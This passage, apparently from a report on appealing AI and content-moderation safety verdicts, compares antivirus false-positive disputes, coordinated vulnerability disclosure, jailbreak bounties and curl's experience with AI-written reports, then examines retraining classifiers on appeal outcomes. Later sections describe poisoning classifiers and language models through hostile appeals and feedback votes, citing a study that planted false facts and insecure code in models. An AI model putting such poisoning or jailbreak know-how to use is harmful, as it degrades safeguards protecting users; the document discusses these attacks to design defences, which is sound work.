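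The loss from a wrong refusal is the hardest number to set fairly, because the user bears most of it. Suppose the operator counts that loss at a tenth of its true value in the second row. The total loss then appears to be 14.9 for refusing flagged appeals and 28.6 for examining them, so the operator refuses them. When users' losses are counted in full, the total is 59 for refusing and about 30 for examining.

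## What computer security practice offers

Computer security has separate procedures for false alarms and dangerous flaws. A developer whose harmless program triggers an antivirus warning asks the scanner's maker to review it, and can discuss the case in public. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw reports it privately and publishes it later. The first procedure suits most appeals against AI safety verdicts. The second needs changes, because a company can't remove a classifier's errors the way it patches a program.

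### Disputing a scanner's verdict

Suppose Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows, identifies a developer's new backup program as malware. Microsoft's *Software developer FAQ* tells her to submit the file and wait for a final determination. If she disagrees with the result, she can use the contact form provided with it, and Microsoft investigates further if it thinks that necessary. The FAQ gives no deadline for either stage.

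When security software flags a developer's file by mistake, her users do not have to wait for an appeal. They can usually tell Windows to allow the file if they are very sure that the detection is wrong, as Eric (2026) explains in *Security Software False Positives*. Social networks offer nothing similar for a removed post. Letting users override a detection limits the harm of a false positive, but a malware author can also ask victims to do it.

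The developer cannot get her program approved in advance. Microsoft refuses requests to add programs to its list of known files, and advises developers to sign their programs consistently with a certificate from a trusted authority. Its researchers can then use the signature to identify a program's source and apply what they already know about that source. They sometimes add the program to the known list and, far less often, add the certificate to a list of trusted publishers. That caution is sensible, because trusting a certificate means trusting any program later signed with it, whether by its owner or by someone who stole it.

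A successful appeal may not last. In *A false detection of Windows 10 Defender for my exe file*, a post on Microsoft's forum, the developer ManhNguyen2704 (2024) described a program that Defender had flagged again a few months after Microsoft cleared it. The developer had submitted the program several times without changing it, and each time the detection eventually came back. One forum post can't show how common this is, but it does show that a correct decision on appeal may not stop the system from repeating its original mistake.

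Other companies' scanners may have flagged the program too. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many scanners at once, lets the developer see which ones. VirusTotal's *I am experiencing a false positive* recommends running the analysis again first, in case a scanner's maker has already fixed the error. After that, she has to contact each company whose scanner still flags the program, because VirusTotal issues no verdicts of its own and cannot remove theirs.

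Scanner makers also learn from one another's results, so one company's mistake can spread. VirusTotal (2015) called this a "snowball effect" and described an attempt to prevent it. VirusTotal collected trusted programs from very large software developers and alerted any antivirus company that flagged one. It also tagged these files when passing them to antivirus companies, so that the companies could ignore mistaken detections. The project was not aimed at small developers, such as a two-person firm with a backup program.

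Copied verdicts can even remain after the original mistake is corrected. For example, three of five scanners might flag any file that at least two others flag. The other two wrongly flag the backup program, and the three copy them. The developer gets the first two verdicts corrected, but the three copiers still flag the program because each is copying the other two. If she then gets one copier to examine the program independently and clear it, the last two clear it as well, because each now finds only one other scanner flagging it.

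A scanner maker can break such a loop by deciding for itself. According to *Handling False Positives* by ReversingLabs, the company first rescans a disputed file. If the file is still flagged as malicious, its analysts research the program and its maker, notify the makers of the other scanners, and correct their own classification without waiting for anyone else. If they confirm a false positive, they also look for the cause of the error. An AI developer that buys a classifier from another company could likewise correct its own verdict first, then raise the cause of the error with the supplier.

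### Disputes at a library of AI models

Hugging Face, the library of AI models, scans every file in a repository each time its owner saves a change, according to its *Malware Scanning*. It advises owners to remove any file labelled unsafe, after which the repository appears safe again. This is good advice for someone who uploaded malware by accident, but the owner of a harmless model that was labelled unsafe would have to delete the model to follow it.

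CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, had this problem with several repositories, including a model that rates the severity of software flaws. Its representative asked how to report the mistake in a forum thread called *Unsafe classification and false-positive*. The person who replied wasn't sure and pointed to the documentation on scanning Pickle files. Hugging Face may well have handled the case another way, but if security specialists have to ask on a forum how to appeal, a hobbyist is unlikely to manage it.

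Because the library shows the most severe label from any scanner, an owner must win every dispute to remove the warning. If three scanners have flagged a file and each verdict has an 80% chance of being corrected within a week, the chance that all three are corrected in that time is about 51%, assuming the corrections are independent.

According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, the library has added a scanner that the security company JFrog built to reduce false alarms. JFrog cites a test file that existing scanners marked unsafe, although its name described it as benign and any detection as a false positive. The name was accurate, but a reviewer should ignore it because an attacker could choose the same one. Under the library's display rule, a scanner with fewer false alarms can add a warning but can't cancel another scanner's.

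Better scanners would leave fewer verdicts to dispute. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a tool that allows only functions on a manually reviewed list. In the company's test, it caught every malicious file and correctly classified 99% of the safe ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 1,000 of every 100,000 harmless files, and their owners would have good grounds to complain. The malicious files in the test were artificial, made by inserting harmful code into clean ones, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the tool would work against attackers who adapt to it.

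### What a successful appeal should protect

Google Safe Browsing warns people before they open a dangerous website. The warning stays until Google verifies that the site is no longer harmful, either automatically or after the owner requests a review. Heinichen (2016) explained in *Protecting users from repeatedly dangerous sites* that a small number of sites exploited this process by stopping the harm just long enough to pass the review, then resuming it.

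Google responded by classifying such sites as "Repeat Offenders". It emails the owner, keeps the warning up and accepts no further review requests for 30 days. The rule still applies, according to a Google page last updated in December 2025.

Suppose a scam site operates for two days before Google catches it, then cleans up and passes a review one day later. By repeating this cycle, it can deceive visitors without a warning on two days out of every three. If Google imposes the 30-day wait after every relapse, the share falls to two days out of 33, or about 6%. The owner can still move to a new address, but has to attract visitors there from scratch.

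Safe Browsing's rule covers a kind of abuse that Article 23 of the DSA misses. Article 23's rule against manifestly unfounded complaints would not apply to the scammer's requests for review, which were all well founded because the site was clean whenever Google checked it. Google instead looks at what the owner does after a successful review.

The 30-day wait would be harsh on someone whose site had been hacked repeatedly. Heinichen said that Google would not treat hacked sites as Repeat Offenders, and defined the offence by its purpose, which was to win a review. The current page defines Repeat Offenders as sites that repeatedly switch back and forth "within a short window of time", and omits both the purpose and the exemption for hacked sites. An owner who keeps removing malware that an intruder keeps putting back would fit that definition.

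A successful appeal should clear the item the reviewer examined, but not excuse what the owner does next. If the network restores the history teacher's clip of a Nazi rally, it should cancel her strike but still run her next upload through the classifier. Clearance should also last as long as the item stays the same, which is what the developer whose unchanged program Defender kept flagging needed. A computer can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. The operator should reopen the case only if new evidence suggests that the reviewer was wrong.

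Clearing a fixed version works less well for things that change constantly. A post may link to a page whose contents the author can later replace, and an account has no fixed version. The operator has to keep checking both after the appeal.

### Reporting a dangerous flaw

Scanner disputes are mostly about false positives. When someone discovers that a safety system lets harmful items through, security practice offers coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately and publishing it only after the owner has had time to fix it. It normally has four steps:

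1. A researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately to the company responsible, with instructions for reproducing it.
2. The company acknowledges the report and checks whether the flaw is real.
3. The company develops a repair while both sides agree on a publication date.
4. The company releases the repair and the details become public. If the company misses the deadline, the researcher may publish anyway.

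A researcher who gets no answer from a company can ask CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, to step in. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that the centre checks the report, decides whether to help and then tries to contact the company. It turns away some valid reports because they are minor or it lacks staff.

Google Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, sets its own deadlines. The two organisations' periods differ considerably:

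| Organisation | Usual period | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Shorter for flaws that attackers already use, longer if the repair requires changing a technical standard |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days for a repair, then 30 days for users to install it | 14 more days if the company commits to a repair in that time; 7 days instead of 90 for flaws already in use |

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* counts the time until public disclosure from the initial report, while a CERT/CC guide counts it from CERT/CC's first attempt to contact the company and allows some negotiation. If a company releases its fix during Google Project Zero's 14-day extension, Project Zero still publishes the details by day 120. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, it allows a three-day extension and publishes by day 37.

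CERT/CC defends publishing flaws that have not been repaired. It argues that flaws often become public before the company has had a fair chance to repair them, and that researchers with no responsible route to publication feel driven to release the details themselves to force the company to act. When a company disputes CERT/CC's assessment, CERT/CC also publishes the company's statement. Few appeal systems publish both sides of a disagreement between a user and a platform, which usually ends in a private message.

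In July 2025 Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero publicly discloses the existence of a report within about a week. The trial was meant to speed up repairs that one company has to pass to another before users receive them. The team's public list, last updated on 3 November 2026, shows that it reported a flaw in part of Apple's macOS on 30 October and that the deadline expires on 28 January 2027. This tells readers which company to press for a repair without explaining how to exploit the flaw.

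Deadlines give the person reporting a flaw some power over the company. The teacher has no comparable power, since the DSA sets no fixed deadline for deciding her complaint, but she can tell a newspaper about the removal at any time without endangering anyone. A researcher who has found a way to get weapon instructions out of an AI model cannot responsibly do the same.

### Safe harbour and safety bounties

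A researcher testing for false negatives looks just like an attacker to an AI developer, because both send dangerous requests, change the wording slightly and note what gets through. The developer may ban the researcher's account or sue them for breaching its terms.

A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish people who test its systems in good faith and follow published rules. The rules typically require researchers to leave other people's data alone, stop once they have demonstrated the flaw and report it promptly. The promise binds only the company that makes it, so a prosecutor or another company can still take action. For AI models, the promise should also rule out account bans, because a researcher who loses access can't check whether the fix worked.

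Attackers can abuse a safe harbour by claiming after a ban that they were only doing research. The company can guard against this by checking the order of events. Someone who registered a test account beforehand, or reported the flaw before the company noticed anything, has much better evidence of good faith than someone who first mentions research in an appeal.

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed adapting these practices to general-purpose AI. They called for standardised flaw reports, disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and a shared system for passing reports to every organisation affected. Sharing reports matters because a method that defeats one company's safeguards may also defeat another's, and the second company can fix the flaw only if it knows about it.

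Some AI developers also pay for reports. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of dangerous questions. The fixed set of questions makes a claim fairly easy to check. A bounty for false positives would be harder to run, because even if a classifier wrongly flags only one harmless item in a thousand, people can generate as many examples as they like, and paying for each would cost too much. Paying for a pattern of errors, such as Twitter's suspensions over the word "Memphis", would make more sense.

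### How AI-written reports overwhelmed curl

Rewards also attract people with nothing useful to report. This happened to curl, a free data-transfer program maintained by a small team and used in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations.

During 2025 the curl project received more and more reports of flaws that AI models had invented. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg first made reporters declare whether they had used AI. At first three or four admitted it, but later nobody did. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming them helped a little. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports.

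curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, to the software host GitHub. Within weeks Stenberg called this a mistake. In *curl security moves again* (2026), he complained that GitHub emailed the full text of confidential reports and gave curl no way to publish invalid ones. He wanted to ban abusive users, limit how often people could report, label junk for later study and publish every resolved report, including invalid ones. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March but without paying bounties.

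The invented reports almost disappeared, but the workload grew. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) described about twice as many reports as in 2025, nearly all of them written with AI and most of them good. The team confirmed 15% to 16% as vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as before AI-written reports became common. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend.

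It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty. Reports fell sharply in February, when curl had both stopped paying and changed platforms. AI tools were also getting better at finding real flaws. Removing the reward probably discouraged people who were guessing, but it did not discourage everyone with a capable model.

By May curl was receiving more than one report a day. At that rate, about five reports a month would describe real vulnerabilities and 25 would not. Many of the 25 would still be useful, since around 43% of all reports earlier in the year described ordinary bugs. An operator who counted only the 15% that were real vulnerabilities would underestimate the value of the reports, just as someone who looks only at the reversal rate may miss signs in failed appeals that a rule is confusing.

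Better reports can take longer to handle than junk. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg described spending almost whole days checking claims, assessing their importance, writing fixes and explaining them to the public. He already worked about 50 hours in a normal week, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

The curl project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. One person emailed a report anyway to Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, and he ignored it. No emergency came up, and the maintainers caught up on neglected work. According to the post, though, reports might have just piled up for August, and it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited.

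The break was riskier than its quiet outcome suggests. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a user's computer, and the curl team confirmed it within hours. If the report had arrived on 1 July, it would have waited almost five weeks unless it reached the team through a paying customer. A platform covered by the DSA could not lawfully stop taking complaints like this, but it can hire more reviewers, which curl can't easily afford.

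curl also had to defend a decision on appeal. A reporter wanted a CVE identifier, the standard label for a publicly known vulnerability, for a bug that curl had fixed in December 2025 and considered too unlikely to cause harm. The reporter took the dispute to MITRE, the organisation that decides such appeals. MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June, received much the same answer each time and then upheld the refusal. A single request for the public record of the original discussion would have spared an overloaded team some work.

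Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess and repair them. Only high and critical ones stay private. The team accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the lesser flaws. More than 90% of recent submissions have fallen below the high category, so the public can now help with most of the work.

### Which disputes can be open

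A similar division by severity would suit AI safety verdicts if it accounts for how classifiers differ from ordinary software. A programmer can fix a bug and add a test that fails if the bug returns. But a classifier's errors are statistical, so after a repair it may handle the reported example correctly and still fail on a paraphrase, or the old error may return in the next version.

Checking a repair takes many examples. Suppose a repaired classifier still misses 5% of a certain kind of dangerous request. A researcher who tests it on 20 such requests, chosen at random, has a 36% chance of seeing no failures and concluding that the problem is gone. She would need 59 tests with no failures to rule out a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence.

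When a scanner wrongly flags a harmless file, the scanner's maker can come close to patching the error by adding that exact file to a list of exceptions, because an honest developer has no reason to alter it. Blocking an exact copy of a harmful item achieves much less, because an attacker can change a few bytes or words and try again.

The deadline for publication also has to change. Project Zero can publish after 90 days because a repair usually exists by then or is close. An AI developer may have no complete repair for a new jailbreak after 90 days, or after a year. Publishing the method then would help attackers without giving users anything to install. The developer can instead disclose early that someone has reported a flaw, and which product and type of harm it concerns. Later, it can disclose whether independent testers still find the flaw. The method should go only to those testers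 and to other companies that may have the same problem.

False positives seldom need such care. If the doctor publishes her blocked question about snake venom, other doctors learn that the classifier gets such questions wrong, and an attacker learns that it blocks them, which helps the attacker very little. Exceptions include a removed video that shows someone's private life, and a large collection of blocked and permitted versions of the same request, which would reveal the classifier's boundary. The operator should also be careful when explaining a correction. It can safely say that a file turned out to be harmless, but if it says that the scanner will trust any file with a certain feature, attackers could add that feature to malicious files.

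| Dispute | Suitable handling |
|---|---|
| A scanner flags a harmless file | Open, if the developer agrees |
| A platform removes a lawful post | Open if the user wishes, with other people's details hidden |
| A classifier keeps blocking one kind of harmless request | Open, without scores or large sets of test results |
| A platform leaves up a harmful post | Private until the platform decides, since publicity would bring the post more viewers |
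| A filter misses a new form of ordinary spam | Open or private, depending on how easily others could copy it |
| A method gets weapon instructions out of an AI model | Private, with only the existence and status of the report made public |

Users will not always know which row their case belongs in. The curl project lets unsure reporters submit privately first, and tells them if the flaw is minor enough to discuss in public. AI developers should do the same, because they cannot make a report private again once it is public.

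## Using appeal outcomes to improve the classifier

A granted appeal corrects one decision, but the classifier will repeat the mistake until the operator fixes it. Appeals are a good way to find such mistakes, but they are a poor sole source of training data because they rarely reveal harmful items that the classifier missed, and attackers can use them to add false labels.

In *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, described how Meta reversed individual removals without correcting the system that caused them. A Facebook user in Colombia had posted a parody of the national police crest in which officers beat someone on the ground. A reviewer mistakenly added the image to a bank of digital fingerprints that Meta uses to find and remove copies of banned images, and in January 2022 the system removed the user's post.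 Of the 215 people who appealed against removals of the cartoon, 210 won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank.

Meta's warning system alerted its engineers to the successful appeals around the time of the removal, but nobody had re-examined the image by the time the Board raised the case a month later. The user in the case had also appealed and lost, because Meta decided on review that the cartoon broke a different rule. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong, restored the remaining copies and cancelled the associated strikes.

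### From a reversal to a repair

An operator can turn reversals into a better classifier in eight steps:

1. Record why the reviewer reversed the verdict.
2. Set aside reversals that do not reflect a mistake by the classifier.
3. Have other reviewers judge a sample of the rest again, without knowing the outcome.
4. Group the confirmed mistakes by cause.
5. Choose a remedy for each group.
6. Test the change on items the classifier has not learned from, and on known harmful ones.
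7. Release the change gradually.
8. Keep the old version, and a record of which labels went into the new one.

The second step is to remove appeals that were granted out of goodwill. A platform may forgive a long-standing user's first offence without judging the post harmless. Labelling that post "harmless" in the training data would teach the classifier to allow similar posts from anyone.

TSPA explains that platforms can judge an appeal under the current policy even if the removal happened under an earlier one, so they do not have to keep staff trained on old versions. If an appeal succeeds because the policy changed, the reversal can be used as training data for the new rule, but it does not show that the classifier made a mistake under the old one.

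An appeal decided on new evidence can mislead the classifier if the training data leaves that evidence out. A reviewer restored the history teacher's clip of a Nazi rally after looking at her course page. If the classifier is trained on only the clip and the label "harmless", it learns that rally footage is acceptable in general, even though the reviewer accepted this clip because of the course.

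The blind second review is meant to catch reviewers' mistakes. It should include some refused appeals, because a reviewer who applies a rule wrongly in the same way as the classifier will refuse the appeals that would have revealed the error.

Grouping complaints helps developers identify the classifier's faults. Wikimedia's developers discussed this for ORES, a system that scores edits to Wikipedia, in *Save ORES-guided edit-review decision data to improve accuracy of ORES models* (2016). Stored false positives helped them notice trends and decide what to work on. But one developer recalled a warning that editors' recorded decisions were not directly suitable for training, because ORES had influenced them. A model trained on those decisions would partly learn from ORES's own scores.

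The right remedy depends on the fault:

| What went wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A rule catches the wrong items | A filter suspends people for writing "Memphis" | Rewrite the rule |
| A threshold is too low | Harmless posts in one category score just above it | Raise that category's threshold |
| The classifier lacks information | The teacher's rally clip | Supply the context, or send such cases to a person |
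| The classifier has learned the wrong distinction | It treats medical questions about venom as weapons research | Retrain it on new examples |

Retraining is the least predictable of the four because it can change verdicts on posts unrelated to any appeal. Fixing a word list affects only posts that contain the word in question.

Testing a new classifier before launch is essential. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview based on Google's experience of fighting abuse, recommends a "golden dataset" of attacks and normal content that the classifier must handle correctly before it launches. The operator should check each kind of harm separately. If 20 of 2,000 harmful test items concern explosives, a classifier that misses all 20 can still catch 99% of the harmful items.

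The test items and close copies of them must also stay out of the training data. Agarwal and colleagues warn that tuning a system against a known audit set inflates the precision measured on that set. If an operator fixes every error an audit finds and then reruns the same audit, the score will improve whether or not the classifier has improved on anything else.

Bursztein also suggests a "dark launch", in which the new classifier runs on live traffic without acting on it. Reviewers can then focus on items where the old and new versions disagree. If that goes well, the operator can let the new version decide 1% of cases, then 10%. Going back to the old version does not undo the new one's verdicts, so the operator would have to recheck those as well.

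### One case or every case

Correcting only the case under appeal limits the damage if the reviewer is wrong, because an attacker who wins gets only one post back. The cartoon case involved a hasty general rule, in which one mistaken entry in a bank led to removals across the whole platform.

The argument for changing the rule is that most people whom the classifier wrongly penalizes never appeal, so reversing individual decisions doesn't help them. Facebook restored Lance Brown Eyes's name but kept suspending other Native Americans. Leaving the rule unchanged also causes trouble for people who do appeal. TSPA notes that if moderation and appeals apply different standards, the same penalty can be lifted and reimposed repeatedly.

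Suppose a faulty classifier rule causes 1,000 wrongful removals a month, and 50 of the affected users appeal and win. Changing the rule would spare the other 950 but let through 19 more harmful posts a month. The change is worthwhile if one of those posts does less than 50 times as much harm as one wrongful removal. That is probably the case for tasteless jokes but not for instructions for making a pathogen.

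How widely a decision applies should also depend on how similar the cases are. Under its charter, Meta must consider applying the Board's decisions to "identical content with parallel context". Copies of the cartoon generally meet both conditions, but copies of the rally clip don't have parallel context, because one may have a teacher's commentary and another a caption praising the speaker.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that some of its teams use. It pauses enforcement against a group of matching items after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successes to failures is reasonable, so that people can review the items. Reviewers can then move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which protects later copies. For some banks, teams remove items with high appeal rates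 within 48 hours.

Of the 215 appeals over the cartoon, 210 succeeded, which would surely have tripped such a breaker. A propaganda video might also trip it if a few hostile appellants won by chance. For the worst kinds of harm, a pause should therefore hold new copies for human review instead of letting them through.

Another middle course is to keep a library of precedents. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a system developed at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. It summarises each new post in a fixed format and retrieves the 16 most similar past cases. It then discards any that aren't similar enough to the post and applies the most common label among the rest. If none remain, a person decides.

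An operator using CaseLaw can apply a reversal by changing a label in the library, without retraining. Each case has its own similarity threshold, which the developers set by checking how many violations it helps catch and how many safe posts it wrongly flags. With a strict threshold, correcting the cartoon's label would protect few posts other than near-copies.

Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women and set aside 5,000 to test the system. A revised policy changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. After the revision, the system's average precision across four risk levels fell only slightly, from 84.6% to 82.9%, while a fine-tuned model's fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. The fine-tuned model had probably not learned the new labels, so the comparison is better evidence that a library can be updated easily than that it beats a freshly retrained model.

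### Why appeals alone make a classifier lenient

People complain far more often when a platform removes their own posts than when it leaves someone else's up. In the first half of 2025, excluding advertisements, Google received 483,750 complaints about action it had taken on YouTube and 5,782 about its failure to act on a report, a ratio of 84 to 1.

The record of errors is probably even more lopsided for AI models than for social networks. A stranger can report a dangerous post on a social network, but when a model answers a dangerous question in a private chat, the only person who knows is the one who wanted the answer. The developer has to find such failures through its own tests and monitoring, and through confidential reports from researchers.

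When a poster's appeal corrects the classifier, the correction always changes a label from "harmful" to "harmless". Refused appeals don't offset this, because they only give the classifier confirmed examples of violations it had already flagged.

Suppose a platform checks a million items and removes those scoring 0.8 or higher. It is considering raising the threshold to 0.9 because most successful appeals concern items that score between 0.8 and 0.9. That range contains 800 harmless items and 1,500 harmful ones. One in five people whose item is wrongly removed appeals and wins, and one in 500 missed violations leads to a successful complaint from someone who reported it.

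| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 1,000 | 200 |
| Missed violations | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| All errors | 2,000 | 2,700 |
| Errors that complaints reveal | 202 | 45 |

The higher threshold raises errors by 35%, but errors measured by complaints fall by 78%. An operator that relied on complaints would therefore think the change had worked, and might well raise the threshold again.

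A random audit would catch the problem. Reviewers checking 100,000 items chosen at random from the million would expect to find about 250 missed violations at the new threshold, compared with 100 at the old one. Reviewing 100,000 mostly harmless items every month is a lot of work, so the operator can sample more heavily among items that score just below the threshold and correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the number of missed violations.

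Google already runs audits of this kind. For Maps, people check a random sample of all contributions, including those the system left up, and in early 2025 they found that 88% of its automated decisions were correct. For YouTube, reviewers judge a sample of video views. The share of views that went to violating videos rose from 0.10–0.12% in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.14–0.15% in the second. Complaints from people whose videos YouTube removed could not have revealed that rise. The measure leaves out spam and gives little weight to violating videos that few people watch, so it would be a weak check on, say, bomb-making videos with a small audience.

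The distinction between complaints and audits dates back to at least 2010. In *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2*, a Wikipedia discussion from that year about a bot that removes vandalism, a contributor explained that the bot's false positive rate of 0.25% came from people checking random edits. The number of false positives that users reported had "no bearing" on it.

User reports also help correct the bias towards leniency, because they point to harmful items that the classifier passed. But they are another skewed sample, since users may be selective and strategic in what they flag, as the University of Michigan's *wisedex phase 2 proposal*, a plan for work on misinformation, notes. Reports are most useful for discovering a new kind of harm, and audits for measuring how common it is.

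An operator that adjusts its classifier regularly should watch several measures. In *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026) simulated moderators that repeatedly compared a platform with targets for several properties, such as the amount of harmful content and user activity. They kept the platform closer to its targets than the alternatives did and used severe penalties more selectively. The results come from simulations, but the reasoning applies to classifier thresholds, because an operator with a target for reversals and none for missed harm will gradually remove less.

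### Weighting appeals to represent everyone

Appeals are also unrepresentative of the people whose posts the classifier removed. A standard statistical remedy is to give more weight to appeals from people who rarely appeal:

w = 1 / P(appeal | x)

Here w is the weight of an appealed case, and P(appeal | x) is the probability of an appeal given x, which is what the operator knows about the case, such as the language, the penalty and the type of account. The operator can estimate this probability from its records, which include every removal and every appeal. If people appeal one in 20 removals in a group, each appeal represents 20 removals.

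Take a platform that has removed 1,000 posts by professional creators and 1,000 by casual users:

| | Professional creators | Casual users |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 400 | 50 |
| Successful appeals | 40 | 15 |
| Weight of each appeal | 2.5 | 20 |
| Estimated wrongful removals | 100 | 300 |

Without weights, 12% of the appeals succeed, and 73% of the successful ones come from professionals, so a classifier trained on them would mostly learn about professionals' posts. Weighting the appeals gives an estimated error rate of 20% (400 of 2,000 removals), and three-quarters of the errors affect casual users.

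The method works if the people who appeal resemble the rest of their group, but often they don't, because people know things about their own posts that the operator doesn't. Suppose casual users with a good case are much more likely to appeal, so that 30 of the group's 50 appeals succeed, but the classifier was still wrong about only 300 casual users. The weighted estimate for the group is now 600, twice the true number.

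Weighting also cannot help where nobody appeals. If the platform locks banned users out of the appeal form, there are no appeals from them to weight. Weighting posters' appeals cannot help with missed violations either, because the people who posted them have nothing to appeal.

The third difficulty is that large weights magnify mistakes. If one person in 1,000 files an appeal, a single mistaken reversal counts as 1,000 wrongful removals. The operator can limit this by capping the weights, but a cap brings back some of the original bias.

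Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by using reversals only to establish a minimum number of errors. An operator that needs an estimate can check its weights against a small random audit. In the example of the eager casual users, the weighted figure implies that 120 of 200 randomly chosen removals were wrong. Reviewers would find about 60 wrong removals, so the operator would know not to trust the weights.

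### When attackers supply the labels

Label poisoning through appeals can look negligible in the totals. Suppose a platform decides 10,000 appeals, of which 5% are hostile. Honest appeals succeed 30% of the time and hostile ones 10% of the time:

- 9,500 honest appeals produce 2,850 correct labels;
- 500 hostile appeals produce 50 false ones.

Only 50 of the 2,900 new "harmless" labels (1.7%) are false, but attackers can concentrate their appeals on one narrow subject, such as propaganda for a particular armed group. If all 50 false labels concern that subject and only 60 correct ones do, then 50 of the 110 labels on it (45%) are false. A classifier retrained on the new labels could learn to allow that propaganda while its overall accuracy hardly changed.

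Weighting would make this worse. If people rarely appeal about that subject, every false label gets a high weight, and the attackers' 50 appeals could count as several thousand.

Attackers have tried to corrupt filters through user feedback. According to Bursztein, some of the most advanced spammer groups reported large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam". At least four large attempts took place between late November 2017 and early 2018. Like an appeal, a "not spam" report claims that a flagged item is harmless, but it is much easier to abuse at scale because anyone with an account can click a button thousands of times, whereas an appeal normally has to convince a reviewer.

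Many AI models now learn from a similar button that lets users approve or reject a reply. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied whether someone who can only write prompts and vote on the replies could plant false information in a model. The experiments used small open models with about 7 billion parameters. Given a true and a false statement about financial news, one of these models initially chose the false one 34% of the time. After training on 100 poisoned votes mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, it chose the false one 73% of the time.

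The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned votes, and adding ordinary votes did little to weaken their effect. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the poisoned votes all push in the same direction, and ordinary votes don't counteract them because they concern other things. If classifiers behave similarly, the 1.7% figure should give platforms little reassurance.

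The effect was much weaker when the model answered freely. For invented facts, even 5,000 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000 produced false content in only 16% of answers. With far less poisoning, however, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of answers. The study also concerns models that learn from unreviewed votes. A platform that trains only on appeals decided by people is harder to poison, and commercial developers may have filters that the experiments lacked.

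Researchers are also trying to calculate how much damage poisoning could do at worst. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops guaranteed limits on that damage for models that keep learning while an attacker adapts to them. The paper applies these limits to a simple model that rates the helpfulness of AI replies from a weighted sum of features. Production classifiers are far more complicated, so operators can't yet rely on such guarantees.

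### Keeping false labels out

Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples one user can contribute, or giving each further example less weight. If the weights are reduced, an account's first label might count fully, its second as a half, its third as a third, and so on. Fifty labels from one account would then count as about 4.5. An honest shop with 50 wrongly removed listings loses influence over the classifier in the same way, but it still gets its listings back.

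Caps fail when the attacker has enough accounts. The table continues the example with 50 false and 60 honest labels, and assumes that each honest label comes from a different account:

| Defence | False labels left | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 45% |
| One label per account, attackers use 10 accounts | 10 | 14% |
| One label per account, attackers use 50 accounts | 50 | 45% |
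| A second blind review that rejects 90% of false labels and 5% of honest ones | 5 | 8% |

The second review is the best of these and need not take long. At five minutes each, checking all 110 labels takes about nine hours. Checking every successful appeal on a large platform would be impractical, so the operator should concentrate on subjects with few honest reversals, where a small number of false labels can do the most damage.

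The operator can require similar reversals from accounts that appear independent before changing the classifier. It should also count a group of near-identical items as one. Lu and colleagues warn that many near-identical cases in a library can repeat the same labelling error and outvote the other cases. When 16 cases vote, nine copies of one wrongly cleared post are enough to decide the result.

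This requirement can disadvantage small communities. Speakers of Maltese, for example, may never produce enough independent reversals to trigger a change, even if the classifier often makes errors in their language. A person should review such cases after two or three reversals.

The operator can quarantine new labels for a few weeks before adding them to the training data. During that time, it can look for links between the accounts that won appeals and see what their owners post next. An attacker who wins an appeal and immediately uploads 30 similar items reveals the attack. A history teacher who wins an appeal doesn't have to wait for her clip, because the platform restores it at once and delays only the label. However, the classifier will keep removing other history teachers' clips until the quarantine ends.

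User reports need the same protection. They help offset the leniency a classifier learns from appeals, but attackers can use them to make it too strict. Bursztein describes people using feedback systems to attack competitors and personal enemies, and advises companies never to let feedback lead directly to a penalty. For example, if a hundred linked accounts report a rival's advertisements as fraudulent, those reports should not be used to train the classifier to treat the advertisements as fraud.

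For the most severe harms, successful appeals should never loosen a classifier without human approval, however many there are. If many doctors win appeals over questions about venom, specialists should investigate, decide which medical questions the classifier can safely allow, write that into the rule, and test the new version against known attempts to obtain weapons information. A false label among the appeals can then waste some of the specialists' time, but it can't change the classifier by itself.
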